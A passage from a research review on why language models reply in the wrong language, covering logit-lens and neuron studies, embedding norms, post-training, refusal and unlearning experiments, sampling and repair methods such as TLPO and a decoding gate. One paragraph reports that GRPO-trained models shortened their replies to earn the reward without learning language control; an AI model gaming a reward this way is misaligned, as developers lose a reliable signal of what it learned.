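They tested this by having Aya 23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, which made 108 language pairs. They used the logit lens to check whether the right concept appeared at any intermediate layer, in any language except the one they were translating from. Their measure is the share of all failures that occurred after the model had found the concept:

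(correct at some intermediate layer − correct at the end) / wrong at the end.

Suppose the lens finds the right concept for 80 of 100 words, but only 30 final answers are correct. Translation then accounts for 50 of the 70 failures, or 71%. The table gives the averages over all target languages.

| Language of the original word | Aya 23 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.6% | 68.0% |
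| Hindi | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Aya found the right concept for only 25.3% of the Telugu words, so most of its failures came from not understanding the question and there was little left to translate. Its low figure for Telugu therefore does not mean that it translated well. Translation caused more than half of the failures in 65% of the language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. The highest figures were for low-resource languages or those the model did not officially support, such as 91.1% for Llama from Spanish into Marathi.

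In a smaller test with four language pairs, Llama 3.1 70B found the concept about as often as the 8B version but expressed it correctly more often. A larger model therefore seems to help mainly with the last step, expressing the concept, though translation still accounted for a large share of the remaining failures.

Fewer of the intermediate answers were in English than earlier work implied. English accounted for 48.5% of the correct intermediate answers in Llama and 30.7% in Aya, and most of the rest were in other high-resource languages. Until the final layers, these proportions hardly depended on the language the model was translating into.

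The measure probably overstates the barrier. A concept counts as found if it appears at any of many layers in any of dozens of languages, while the model gets only one chance to produce the right final answer. The evidence is also correlational, because Bafna and colleagues read the layers without changing them. They acknowledge that single words are a very simple task and that the result may not extend to longer text.

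The hypothesis also covers wrong words in the requested language, since a wrong Marathi word is as much a failure as an English one when a model is asked for Marathi. It could explain why models asked for Fongbe often wrote French or Yoruba, but it doesn't explain Llama 3's English replies to German questions well, because Llama 3 could write German.

### Confusion points

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) examines confusion points, the positions in replies where the first token in an unintended language appears. It studies Llama 3 8B on the part of the Language Confusion Benchmark where the prompt is in the expected language, and compares the model with a copy that other developers had trained further on multilingual conversations.

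Whenever Llama 3 switched language, researchers replaced the token where the switch began with the one that the multilingual copy would have produced, then let Llama 3 continue. Average line-level fidelity rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, with increases from 28% to 78.6% in Russian and from 23% to 45% in Korean. Changing one token caused the improvement, which supports the idea that a reply tends to continue in the language it has started in. But nearly a third of the replies still failed, so the model often switched again later.

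To see what happened inside the model just before a switch, Nie and colleagues used TunedLens, a variant of the logit lens that adds a trained correction at each layer. In replies that stayed in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish or Chinese, English tokens dominated the early and middle layers, and tokens of the expected language overtook them in the last few. Before a switch, English tokens stayed ahead in those last layers too. The middle layers looked much the same in both cases, so English dominance there does not by itself predict an English reply.

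The lens only showed where the failure occurred, so the researchers next looked for components that might cause it. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, small units that each add a fixed pattern to the hidden state with varying strength. They scored a neuron by how much its contribution v raised the log-probability of the wrong-language token w:

importance = log p(w with v) − log p(w without v).

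The highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the final layers. The researchers chose 100 neurons in three ways, set them to zero and ran the benchmark again. The table shows the percentage of lines in the expected language, with an average over 14 non-English languages.

| Llama 3 8B | Average | Hindi | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 35.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% | 23.5% |
| Without the neurons most often important | 35.8% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 23.1% |
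| Without the neurons with the highest total importance | 67.1% | 60.0% | 53.5% | 33.3% |
| Without the neurons whose importance fell most in the multilingual copy | 77.8% | 82.7% | 50.0% | 40.3% |
| Multilingual copy | 97.9% | 97.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

This is causal evidence that a few late neurons contribute to the English replies. The second row is a control, and it shows that removing arbitrary influential neurons has almost no effect. The edit did little harm elsewhere. Accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9% on logical inference and from 98.4% to 98.2% on judging sentiment.

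The edited model came within five points of the multilingual copy only in Portuguese, Chinese and Italian, and in Korean it was about 60 points behind. These figures do not support Nie and colleagues' claim that the edit matches multilingual training in most languages. The best selection method also required a multilingual copy for comparison, and a developer who already had one would have less need to edit neurons.

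### How the output language is set

Removing neurons can weaken a model's bias toward English, but it may not be enough to produce another language. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that removing up to 200 language-related neurons at any layer of Qwen3 4B never produced a Chinese reply to an English prompt. Adding a single English-to-Chinese direction to the hidden state did change the reply's language once the direction's strength passed a threshold. The paper infers that the choice of language mostly reaches the output through attention, the part of each layer that carries information forward from earlier tokens.

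Two other studies also point to attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) patched individual heads in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and found that largely the same heads carried the output language for French, German, Italian and Spanish. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) switched off such heads in a model that answers questions about images, and the model fell back on English when the questions were in German or French. With Chinese questions, some other part of the network also carried the language.

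Srivastav (2026) saw a similar fallback in *Steering the Language Axis* after changing the hidden state directly. Srivastav used 20,000 sentence pairs to find the direction that best separated English from Chinese at each layer of Qwen3.5 2B. Pushing the state along that direction at layer 18 of 24 turned English replies into Chinese, with 99.4% of characters in Chinese script. A push of the same size in a random direction gave 2.7%, which shows that the particular direction caused the switch, rather than the disruption that any large push might cause in a small model.

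Srivastav also removed the language information from Chinese runs by setting the state's position on this axis to the average over both languages. This made no difference in the early and middle layers, but at the last layer it cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%, and the replies became mostly English. Llama 3.2 1B behaved the same way, so both models wrote mostly English when the signal favoured neither language. The last layer is easy to disrupt, and steering there tended to produce repetitive nonsense, so this result is less reliable than the one at layer 18.

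In *Language Defaults Before Content*, published in November 2026, Qian and Scherrer made the most careful attempt so far to separate language from content. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time, then repeated this with a state from an unrelated sentence. If both states have the same effect, that effect cannot come from the sentence's content.

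In Gemma 3 4B, copying states had almost no effect before layer 15. At layer 16, copying states from prompts that asked for English switched the output to English, and states from an unrelated sentence worked as well as states from the right one. At layer 17, the right sentence began to work better. The change was clearer on reading-comprehension questions, where accuracy rose from 22% to 71% between layers 16 and 17 with the right state but stayed near chance, at about 26%, with an unrelated one. The two effects appeared in the same order in two other models.

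| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content begins to transfer | Switch between closely related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Gemma, copying switched 68% to 94% of outputs to English, depending on the language pair. It switched at most 44% from Khmer to Chinese and 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the models first form an English default, then the content, and only later settle on a specific other language.

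The copying is causal evidence that English can be imposed more easily than other languages, and at an earlier layer. It is weaker evidence that English is the default, because the copied states came from prompts that requested English. The late switch to other languages may also be partly due to the experiment's design. The failing prompt contained five example translations in its original language, which the model could still use after the researchers replaced the state at the last token. Dumas and colleagues had switched Llama 2 to Italian from layer 12 of 32, though they looked at only one word of output. Qian and Scherrer themselves warn that a failed switch does not mean the information is absent, since other positions may carry it.

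None of the three models had been post-trained, so the lean toward English does not depend on post-training, though post-training may still strengthen or reverse it. An English default cannot explain why GPT-5.1 answered English sentences in Korean or why Claude Opus 4.5 did not return to English. Researchers have not been able to run these experiments on either of those models.

### Embedding norms

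Even when the last hidden state favours the right language, a token from another language can win at the final comparison. Zhang and colleagues, whose *Language Confusion Gate* counted stray characters in commercial models, trace some of these errors to the length of the output embeddings. The logit h · e can also be written as

logit = |h| · |e| · cos(h, e).

Here |h| and |e| are the lengths, or norms, of the two lists treated as arrows in space. The cosine measures how closely the arrows point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. At each step |h| is the same for every token, so only the token's norm |e| and the cosine affect the ranking.

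Suppose |h| is 10. A token in the right language has a norm of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.50, and a foreign token has a norm of 1.2 and a cosine of 0.45. Their logits are

10 × 1.0 × 0.50 = 5.0 and 10 × 1.2 × 0.45 = 5.4.

The foreign token has the higher logit, although its direction matches the hidden state less well. At a temperature of 1, it is about 1.5 times as likely as the right token (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). Dividing each logit by the token's norm reverses the order, giving 5.0 for the right token and 4.5 for the foreign one.

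To see whether real norms favour some languages, the researchers sorted each model's vocabulary by script and calculated the percentage of tokens in each script whose norms were among the model's largest 5%. If script made no difference, every figure in the table would be about 5%.

| Model | Latin | Chinese and Japanese | All other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.61% | 10.74% | 0.14% |
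| Qwen3 30B | 5.50% | 6.52% | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.95% | 4.38% | 1.34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.04% | 0.94% | 2.40% |
| gpt-oss | 7.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Latin tokens are over-represented compared with other scripts in all five models. Chinese and Japanese tokens have an advantage in only some of the models, most of all in Qwen3 8B. In Gemma they have smaller norms than the remaining scripts, so norms should not make Gemma insert Chinese characters into Arabic. The researchers label every script other than Latin, Chinese and Japanese "low-resource", so that group includes Russian and Korean, while Yoruba and Swahili count as Latin.

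The researchers also examined steps where Qwen3 8B was about to sample from candidates that included a token in the wrong language. That token was the most probable one 56.74% of the time, so always taking the top candidate would not prevent the error. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 141 steps, in which only one had no right-language token in the top three. The model nearly always had a suitable token available but ranked it slightly too low. This fits the late failures that Nie and colleagues found better than it fits the translation barrier, where a model often lacks the right word. The languages studied may explain the difference, since Bafna and colleagues found the barrier highest in low-resource languages.

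The norm table shows a correlation between script and norm. The re-ranking comes closer to showing a cause because it changes only the norms. At one such step in Qwen3 8B, dividing by the norms removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten. The researchers used the adjusted rankings to train a small gate that blocks unwanted scripts during generation.

They do not claim that norms explain language confusion in general. Norms cannot explain why Qwen3 confuses Chinese and English, since tokens in both languages tend to have large norms, or why confusion occurs between two languages whose norms are both small. A table sorted by script also cannot show anything about a switch from German to English, because both use the Latin script.

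## Training and decoding experiments that test the causes

The late-layer neurons and embedding norms that favour some languages must come from training, but researchers cannot tell from a finished model which part of training produced them. To find out, they change the training or the way software picks tokens, then count the replies in each language again.

Three proposed causes of English replies lead to different predictions. If the replies come from English's large share of the pretraining text, a model should drift toward English even before post-training. If they come from English-heavy post-training, the drift should appear at that stage, and adding other languages should prevent it. If they come from random sampling, always taking the most probable token should remove most of them. These experiments all use open models from 2025 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not hold for the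 commercial models of autumn 2026.

### Before and after post-training

Marchisio and colleagues ran the Language Confusion Benchmark on four models before and after their developers post-trained them. The table shows line-level fidelity when the prompt is in the language expected of the response, averaged over Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

| Model | Pretrained only | After post-training |
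|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

Almost 90% of Llama 2's pretraining text was English, yet the pretrained model nearly always continued in the language of the prompt. English's share of pretraining therefore cannot by itself explain Llama 2's English replies. Post-training made Meta's models much less likely to reply in the user's language and Cohere's models more likely to, so the effect must depend on what the post-training contains.

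The first column overstates how well the pretrained models answer in the user's language. These models continue documents, and continuing a Korean document in Korean is easier than answering a Korean user in Korean. When an English prompt asked for another language, the pretrained Command R used that language only 1.1% of the time.

With five worked examples in the prompt and no further training, the base model's fidelity rose to 99.0% when the prompt implied the language and 95.0% when the prompt stated it. The examples were never in the expected language, so the model could not copy their language and had to pick up the pattern of answering in the right one. It had evidently gained this ability in pretraining. A single worked example had the opposite effect on the finished Command R, lowering its fidelity from 98.6% to 68.3% when the prompt implied the language.

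### English-only and multilingual tuning

Meta's post-training data is a plausible cause, but the comparison above does not vary it. Marchisio and colleagues tested the effect of post-training data on the pretrained Command R. They trained one copy on English instructions and then on English preferences. They trained another on instructions that were 90% English and preferences that were half English, with most of the non-English material machine-translated.

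| Training added to the pretrained Command R | Lines, language implied | Words, language implied | Lines, language stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| English instructions | 77.8% | 96.2% | 78.3% |
| English instructions and preferences | 74.3% | 90.9% | 85.7% |
| Multilingual instructions | 98.3% | 95.5% | 78.2% |
| Multilingual instructions and preferences | 98.9% | 93.4% | 89.4% |

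English-only training lowered fidelity when the prompt implied the language, and multilingual training raised it to almost 100%. This is the most direct evidence that the language of post-training matters. It is also evidence against the idea that models simply drift toward languages in proportion to their share of the training data, since a model stayed in the user's language even when nine tenths of its instructions were in English.

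The effect is much smaller than in Llama 2, though. Command R lost about 12 points after English-only training, whereas Llama 2 lost more than 90 (on a harder set of languages). Meta may have trained for longer, or Llama 2's heavily English pretraining may have made it more vulnerable, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

When the prompt stated the language, training on English-only instructions worked as well as training on multilingual ones. Those prompts are all in English, so a model mainly needs to have learned to follow English requests such as "Reply in French". Preference training also increased stray words whether or not it was multilingual, which no explanation based on English data predicts.

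### Preference training and rewards for correct answers

Oh and colleagues gave prompts that mix Korean and English to pretrained, preference-trained and reinforcement-trained models from the OLMo 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, all with 32 billion parameters. After instruction and preference training, the models answered in Korean more often, including when English was the expected language. Models that also had reinforcement learning on checkable answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, moved partway back toward English. They suggest that rewarding correct answers favours whichever language the model solves problems in most reliably.

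The same models give a different result for stray characters. This table shows what share of their replies to Korean sentences with English nouns contained characters from an unrelated script, such as Cyrillic or Japanese.

| Stage of training | OLMo 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Instructions | 1.88% | – |
| Instructions and preferences | 7.77% | 2.00% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 10.25% | 9.42% |

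Reinforcement learning therefore reduced one kind of error and apparently increased another. The rise in affected replies at the last OLMo step, from 66 to 87, could be partly chance, but Qwen's rise from 17 to 80 could not. The figure of 80 comes from QwQ, a separate reasoning model that may differ from the preference-trained model in other ways. Because the rates are per reply, longer replies would also raise them even if the error rate per word stayed the same.

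Most of these characters were Cyrillic or Japanese, in conversations that were otherwise only in Korean and English. Neither too much English in the data nor an overcorrection against English explains them.

### Refusal training in twelve languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, trained Llama models to refuse harmful requests and varied the training languages. They started from 8B and 70B models that other developers had edited so that they no longer refused. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. In each pair, the preferred reply refused the request and the rejected one complied, both in the language of the request. The training data had 2,889 pairs for each of 12 European languages.

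The table gives the 8B model's fidelity on 1,400 harmful requests per language.

| Language | Before this training | English pairs only | All languages except English | All 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| French | 97.9% | 95.1% | 77.0% | 22.3% |
| German | 88.1% | 44.6% | 28.6% | 56.9% |
| Czech | 82.1% | 40.8% | 80.9% | 82.4% |
| Slovak | 73.8% | 23.4% | 66.6% | 62.5% |
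| Latvian | 82.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% | 65.7% |

The Czech and Slovak rows fit the idea that English-only training causes drift, but the French and German rows do not. English-only training hardly affected fidelity on French requests, while training on all 12 languages, including French, cut it to 22.3%. Fidelity on German requests fell furthest when the training included no English. In a separate run on German pairs alone, it dropped to 17.0%, so a model that had just trained on German refusals mostly stopped answering in German.

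The way DPO works might explain this. For each pair, its loss is

loss = −log σ(β[g(preferred) − g(rejected)]),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and g is the change in a reply's log-probability since training began. Only the difference between the two replies matters. If the German refusal's log-probability falls by 2 and the German answer's falls by 10, the loss still improves, and the lost probability has to go to something else. A stock English refusal would be an obvious candidate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested, answered harmful German requests in German less than 1% of the time and almost always gave the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." They do not report which language the 8B model fell back on, so this remains a guess.

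The 70B model's language fidelity stayed at or near 100% in almost every language under every training mix. Its lowest score was 86.1%, in Italian, after training on all 12 languages. Training seems much less likely to make a larger model leave the user's language, but the 70B model was also already close to 100% before this training, while the 8B model had lost fidelity during earlier editing (the unedited Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.9% in Slovak). The 8B model's developer had released it as NeuralDaredevil, and it may differ from Llama 3.1 in more than its missing refusals.

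The English-only mix also had a twelfth as much data as the full one, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of language. The results for single training languages are erratic. The 8B model answered 91.9% of Czech requests in Czech after training on Italian alone, but 8.4% after training on German alone. Each language had only one run, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

### Unlearning in English

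Training can also make English less probable. In machine unlearning, developers try to remove something a model has memorised, such as a person's private details, by lowering the probability of answers that contain it. For *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented 40 people and wrote seven questions about each, on topics such as birthday, job and religion. They trained Qwen2 7B and Llama 2 7B on the questions and answers in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean until the models could give the answers almost perfectly. They then applied unlearning to some of the answers, using only the English versions.

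To measure the effect, they split each reply into overlapping sequences of three to six words and calculated the percentage that software identified as being in a different language from the question.

| Language of the question | Qwen2 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 0.5% |
| German | 100% | 0.9% |
| Russian | 100% | 0% |
| Korean | 95.7% | 0% |
| Chinese | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2 now answered nearly everything in Chinese, but it had not forgotten all the facts. On the English questions it was supposed to have forgotten, an automatic comparison with the English reference answers gave it a score of zero. When ChatGPT compared the meaning instead, 43% of its answers were still correct.

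Hwang and colleagues attribute the switch to training that penalises only the English wording of an answer. A model that links English closely to Chinese can avoid the penalty by giving the same answer in Chinese. Llama 2, which has much weaker links between languages, moved the probability to other English words instead. Two further tests support this explanation. Llama 3.1 8B, a more multilingual model, answered English questions in Spanish after English-only unlearning. When the researchers made both multilingual models unlearn the answers in all five languages at once, the models went back to answering in the language of the question.

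The memorised translations were also necessary. When Qwen2 had learned the facts only in English, unlearning them in English caused almost no switching.

The explanation is weaker for Qwen2's replies to German, Russian and Korean questions, which also switched to Chinese even though the training had not penalised answers in those languages. But Llama 3.1 mostly continued to answer German questions in German. The experiment was also small. The scores for forgotten facts are all multiples of 1/14, which suggests that the models were trained to forget the details of only two people.

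A general preference for the language with the most data would not predict a switch from English to Chinese or Spanish. But pretraining probably determined which language was available to switch to. In each model's first layer, the language most similar to English was the one the model switched to: Chinese for Qwen2 and Spanish for Llama 3.1 (German was almost as close).

### Sampling randomness

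If wrong-language words appear because sampling sometimes picks unlikely tokens by chance, a lower temperature should remove them. Marchisio and colleagues varied the temperature for Command R, using prompts written in the language expected for the response.

| Temperature | Word-level fidelity, six languages | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the most probable token) | 97.2% | 96.9% | 95.9% |
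| 0.3 | 96.3% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| 0.7 | 94.2% | 91.8% | 90.3% |
| 1.0 | 86.5% | 74.5% | 74.7% |

Randomness clearly contributes to stray words, especially at a temperature of 1.0. Command R's switches also fit this explanation. At the nine points where its Chinese replies turned to English, the software sampled from an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 1.6 elsewhere, so the model was unusually uncertain.

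But some stray words remained even with no randomness, and sampling had little effect on longer stretches in the wrong language. Line-level fidelity stayed between 96.8% and 98.9% when the prompt implied the language, and between 64.0% and 68.2% when it stated one, across all the temperatures and nucleus sizes tested.

Beam search gives stronger evidence. It follows several continuations at once and keeps those with the highest total probability, rather than drawing tokens at random. When the prompt stated the language, increasing the number of continuations from one to ten lowered Command R's line-level fidelity from 74.1% to 68.4%. Searching more thoroughly for the most probable reply therefore produced more replies in the wrong language. These errors came from the probabilities the model assigned, so reducing the randomness could not have prevented them.

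Even stray characters in Qwen3 8B's output mostly don't come from random sampling, since the wrong-language token is often the most probable one. When Zhang and colleagues, who counted such characters in commercial models, made Qwen3 8B always choose the most probable token, the share of translations with a stray Chinese or Japanese character fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

### Training a model to avoid wrong-language replies

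Training on preferences can push a model away from the expected language, so it can presumably also push it back. In 2025, Nahyun Lee and colleagues tried this with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which trains a model both to imitate the preferred reply and to raise its odds relative to the rejected one. The preferred replies were entirely in the expected language, while the rejected ones mixed in another language.

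Zhang and colleagues later tested the method and found that it worked about as well as their own remedy on Llama 3.1 8B but much less well on Qwen3 8B. The method also lowered accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test, from 46.1% to 43.2% for Llama and from 61.4% to 57.3% for Qwen.

Oh and colleagues used DPO to train OLMo 3.1 32B on which language to choose for mixed-language prompts. They made 1,079 pairs in which the preferred reply was in the language that supplied the prompt's grammar and the rejected one was not. Where possible, they took both replies from the model, so the training compared replies it might produce.

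| Type of prompt | Expected language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| English sentence with Korean nouns | English | 57.4% | 66.3% |
| Korean sentence with English nouns | Korean | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| English sentence with Chinese nouns | English | 32.5% | 49.1% |
| Chinese sentence with English nouns | Chinese | 97.4% | 95.9% |
| Korean instruction, English text | Depends on the task | 77.8% | 84.0% |
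| English instruction, Korean text | Depends on the task | 47.9% | 43.8% |

The model also improved on Chinese, although the training contained no Chinese prompts, so it must have learned something more general than a rule about Korean. But it still used the wrong language when answering a third of the English sentences that contained Korean nouns, and it got worse when an English instruction came with a Korean text. Oh and colleagues attribute the original failures to insufficient training on such prompts rather than a basic limit of the model, but their results only partly support this.

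ORPO and DPO judge whole replies. If a 500-word Korean reply contains one Ukrainian word, the training penalises 499 good words along with the bad one. Choo and colleagues designed TLPO, or token-level policy optimisation, to change only the choice that went wrong. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a training prompt. If the reply contains no wrong-language text, the method discards it.
2. Otherwise, software finds the first token in a wrong language and goes back to the moment before the model chose it.
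3. It takes the 16 most probable tokens at that point, whatever the model actually chose.
4. It tries each one and lets the model write three more tokens, because a single character can take several tokens to complete. A candidate earns a higher reward R if no wrong-language character appears.
5. Each candidate i, with probability pᵢ, gets the score Aᵢ = pᵢ(Rᵢ − μ) / Z. Here μ is the average reward weighted by probability, and Z makes the sizes of the scores add up to 1.
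6. Training raises the probability of candidates with positive scores and lowers the others, with a limit on each change and a penalty for moving far from the original model.

Suppose the only three candidates are two Korean words with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and a Ukrainian word with a probability of 0.5. If the reward is 1 for the Korean words and 0 for the Ukrainian one, μ is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and the scores are +0.375, +0.125 and −0.5. The Korean words' scores keep the three-to-one ratio of their probabilities, so the model's preference between them should survive the training. The usual GRPO method would give both Korean words the same score. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B in Korean, more than 99% of replies were free of errors under every scoring rule, but this one preserved the most accuracy.

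Choo and colleagues compared TLPO with three other training methods on four small models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The table shows the share of replies with no wrong-language words and the average accuracy on a range of tasks, first with English words allowed and then with English counted as an error.

| Training | Error-free replies, English permitted | Accuracy | Error-free replies, English an error | Accuracy |
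|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Imitating good replies | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

When English was permitted, TLPO and plain imitation prevented errors equally well, but TLPO was more accurate. The strict comparison, which did not permit English, is less fair to imitation. Imitation's accuracy is identical on every task in both settings, which suggests that the researchers scored the same models twice and never trained them to avoid English.

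TLPO lowered accuracy by about two points when it suppressed English and by 0.3 points when it permitted English. Choo and colleagues also tried GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a reply free of unwanted languages and −1 for any other, but the replies became steadily shorter. A shorter reply has fewer places for an unwanted language to appear, so the model earned the reward without learning to control its language.

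One of their checks does provide evidence about the cause. In 100 cases where three of the top eight candidate tokens were in the wrong language, training on those eight also lowered the probability of wrong-language tokens outside the eight. The probabilities of tokens in the same language seem to rise and fall together, as they would if the model used a shared signal for each language.

### Blocking or penalising tokens during generation

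Zhang and colleagues left the model unchanged and added a filter, the Language Confusion Gate. It sorts the vocabulary into Latin letters, Chinese and Japanese characters, symbols, and everything else. At each step, a small network uses the model's last hidden state to predict which groups could reasonably come next. If the model might otherwise sample a token from a group the network rules out, the gate blocks that group.

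Several rules limit what it blocks. It never blocks symbols or the "everything else" group, which includes Korean, Arabic and Russian. It always permits the group of the most recent non-symbol token, so it has to block the first English word, or it will permit more Latin letters after it. It also does nothing if the model's leading candidates include no token from the groups it predicts.

The researchers trained the gate on about 78,000 samples in over 200 languages. It learned without human labels, using the model's own top candidates after a correction for embedding norms. In the table, the first two results columns cover translations that should contain no characters from the group in question. The last column covers sentences whose reference translations contain Latin letters, so some English is legitimate.

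| Model | Stray Latin letters | Stray Chinese or Japanese | Latin letters where they may be legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 12.1% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 0.1% | 46.3% → 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% → 2.9% | 3.0% → 0.4% | 42.5% → 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% → 0.5% | 0.2% → 0.1% | 30.9% → 25.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.4% → 0.4% | 1.0% → 0.0% | – |

Translation quality did not fall. The gate left stray Latin letters in 2.0% of Qwen3 8B's translations with the correction for norms and in 6.2% without it, which supports the view that norms contribute to the errors.

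The gate also suppresses some natural code-switching. Human translators used Latin letters in 38.4% of the last group of sentences. Qwen3 8B used them somewhat more often than they did before the gate was added, and about a third less often afterwards. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable and point out that Claude Sonnet 4 used them even less, at 23.3%. In a separate test, the gate allowed 86.7% of the English that annotators had judged natural. It cannot stop an English word from appearing in a Spanish reply.

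Li and colleagues propose soft constrained decoding to keep replies from drifting out of the expected language when retrieved documents are in another language. At each step, it lowers the scores of tokens outside the expected language but doesn't block them. If the penalty takes 2 off a logit, an English word that led by 1 would no longer rank first, but an English name that led by 5 still would. That should spare the most natural code-switching and suppress doubtful cases. Li and colleagues report that the method improved both language fidelity and answers on all three of their datasets, with no training.

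A penalty of this kind works only if the expected language is known. The expected language is easy to identify for a Chinese question with English documents. For a sentence that is half Korean and half English, the hard part is choosing the language, which the penalty cannot do.

### Why a working repair does not identify the cause

The gate blocks a Chinese character in an Arabic sentence whether the cause is a large embedding norm, a tendency learned in post-training or chance in sampling. Its success therefore shows that a suitable Arabic token was available, but little about why the model didn't choose it. Training repairs have the same limitation. Training data that was one-tenth multilingual would probably have kept Command R in the user's language even if the drift had begun in pretraining. The evidence for a cause comes from the other copy of the model, which got worse at staying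 in the user's language when the researchers trained it on only English data.

By that standard, post-training is the best-supported cause, because changes to it have repeatedly created the fault as well as removed it. English-only instructions pushed Command R toward English, but English-only unlearning pushed Qwen2 into Chinese, and refusal training without any English disrupted German, so the evidence does not support blaming English alone. In all three cases, training changed how probable some replies were without protecting the choice of language. There is also evidence that sampling randomness contributes to stray words, mostly at high temperatures.

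None of these studies varied the mix of languages in the pretraining data, so they test its role only indirectly. Harrasse and colleagues did vary it, but in very small models, and they measured internal features instead of replies. A direct test would pretrain several larger models on different mixes, give them all the same post-training and count how often they answer in each language.

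## What users expect and who bears the cost

In most tests of language fidelity, the researchers decided which language was expected. There is much less evidence about what users expect, and it comes from a few hundred chat logs, six annotators and some small studies of bilingual people, nearly all of whom know English well.

### How often users name a language

Before building their benchmark of mixed prompts, Oh and colleagues analysed 335 WildChat conversations that mixed Korean and English. Users stated the language they wanted in only 45 of them, or about 13%. Many of these were translation requests, where naming a language is part of the task. In the other 290, the model had to infer the reply language.

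The most obvious advice to users is to name the language, and models in this benchmark almost never chose the wrong one when the prompt stated it. But these numbers weaken that advice, because few people name the language. Presumably the right choice seems obvious to them, as it would to a bilingual friend. Adding "in English, please" to every message is also work that users with one language never have to do.

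The logs can't show what the 290 silent users wanted, or whether they were happy with the replies. They also leave out people who have stopped mixing languages because of bad experiences. Zhu and Zhao, in *What is Jiaozi*, interviewed ten multilingual people about their use of chatbots. One, a student who speaks Mandarin, English and Japanese, avoids mixing English and Chinese in a prompt because the chatbot might give an unwanted reply in Chinese. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro made this error with English sentences that contained Chinese nouns.

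### How much a wrong language bothers people

The six annotators who chose the expected language for each prompt also rated how serious a mismatch would be. They called it "trivial" if they would not retry, "uncomfortable" if they would name the language in later messages, and "critical" if they would reject the reply and ask again with an explicit instruction. They rated a mismatch uncomfortable or critical for over 92% of the prompts that mixed Korean and English in a sentence. When the instruction was in one language and the text in another, at least two annotators gave one of those ratings in over 90% of cases.

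Most mismatches would therefore change what these people did next. But the combined percentage includes both people who would get a usable answer and only name the language next time, and people who would reject the reply and be left without an answer. The annotators were also imagining the mismatch, and some may have had only a basic knowledge of the other language, so a fluent bilingual might mind less. Counting how often real users repeat a question after a wrong-language reply would be better evidence.

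### Experiments with bilingual users

*Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?* (Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues, 2020) is the largest experiment on language mixing in ordinary chat, though it predates today's chatbots. In it, 91 people from India talked to an English-only chatbot and then to one that mixed Hindi and English. Software of the time mixed languages badly, so a trained linguist secretly rewrote the second chatbot's English messages before the participant saw them. The second chatbot mixed languages in every message for half the participants. For the rest, it began in English, added a little Hindi, and kept mixing only if the participant also mixed.

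On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the English-only chatbot an average of 4.46 for conversational skill and the mixing ones 5.28. For human-likeness, the averages were 4.39 and 5.24. In written comments, 53% of participants indicated that the mixing improved their opinion, 13% that it worsened it, and the rest that it made no difference. Those who disliked it found it too informal, awkwardly constructed or excessive.

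All participants used the English-only chatbot first, so novelty may account for some of the improvement. The researchers chose this order because participants who had already used a language-mixing chatbot would judge an English-only one differently.

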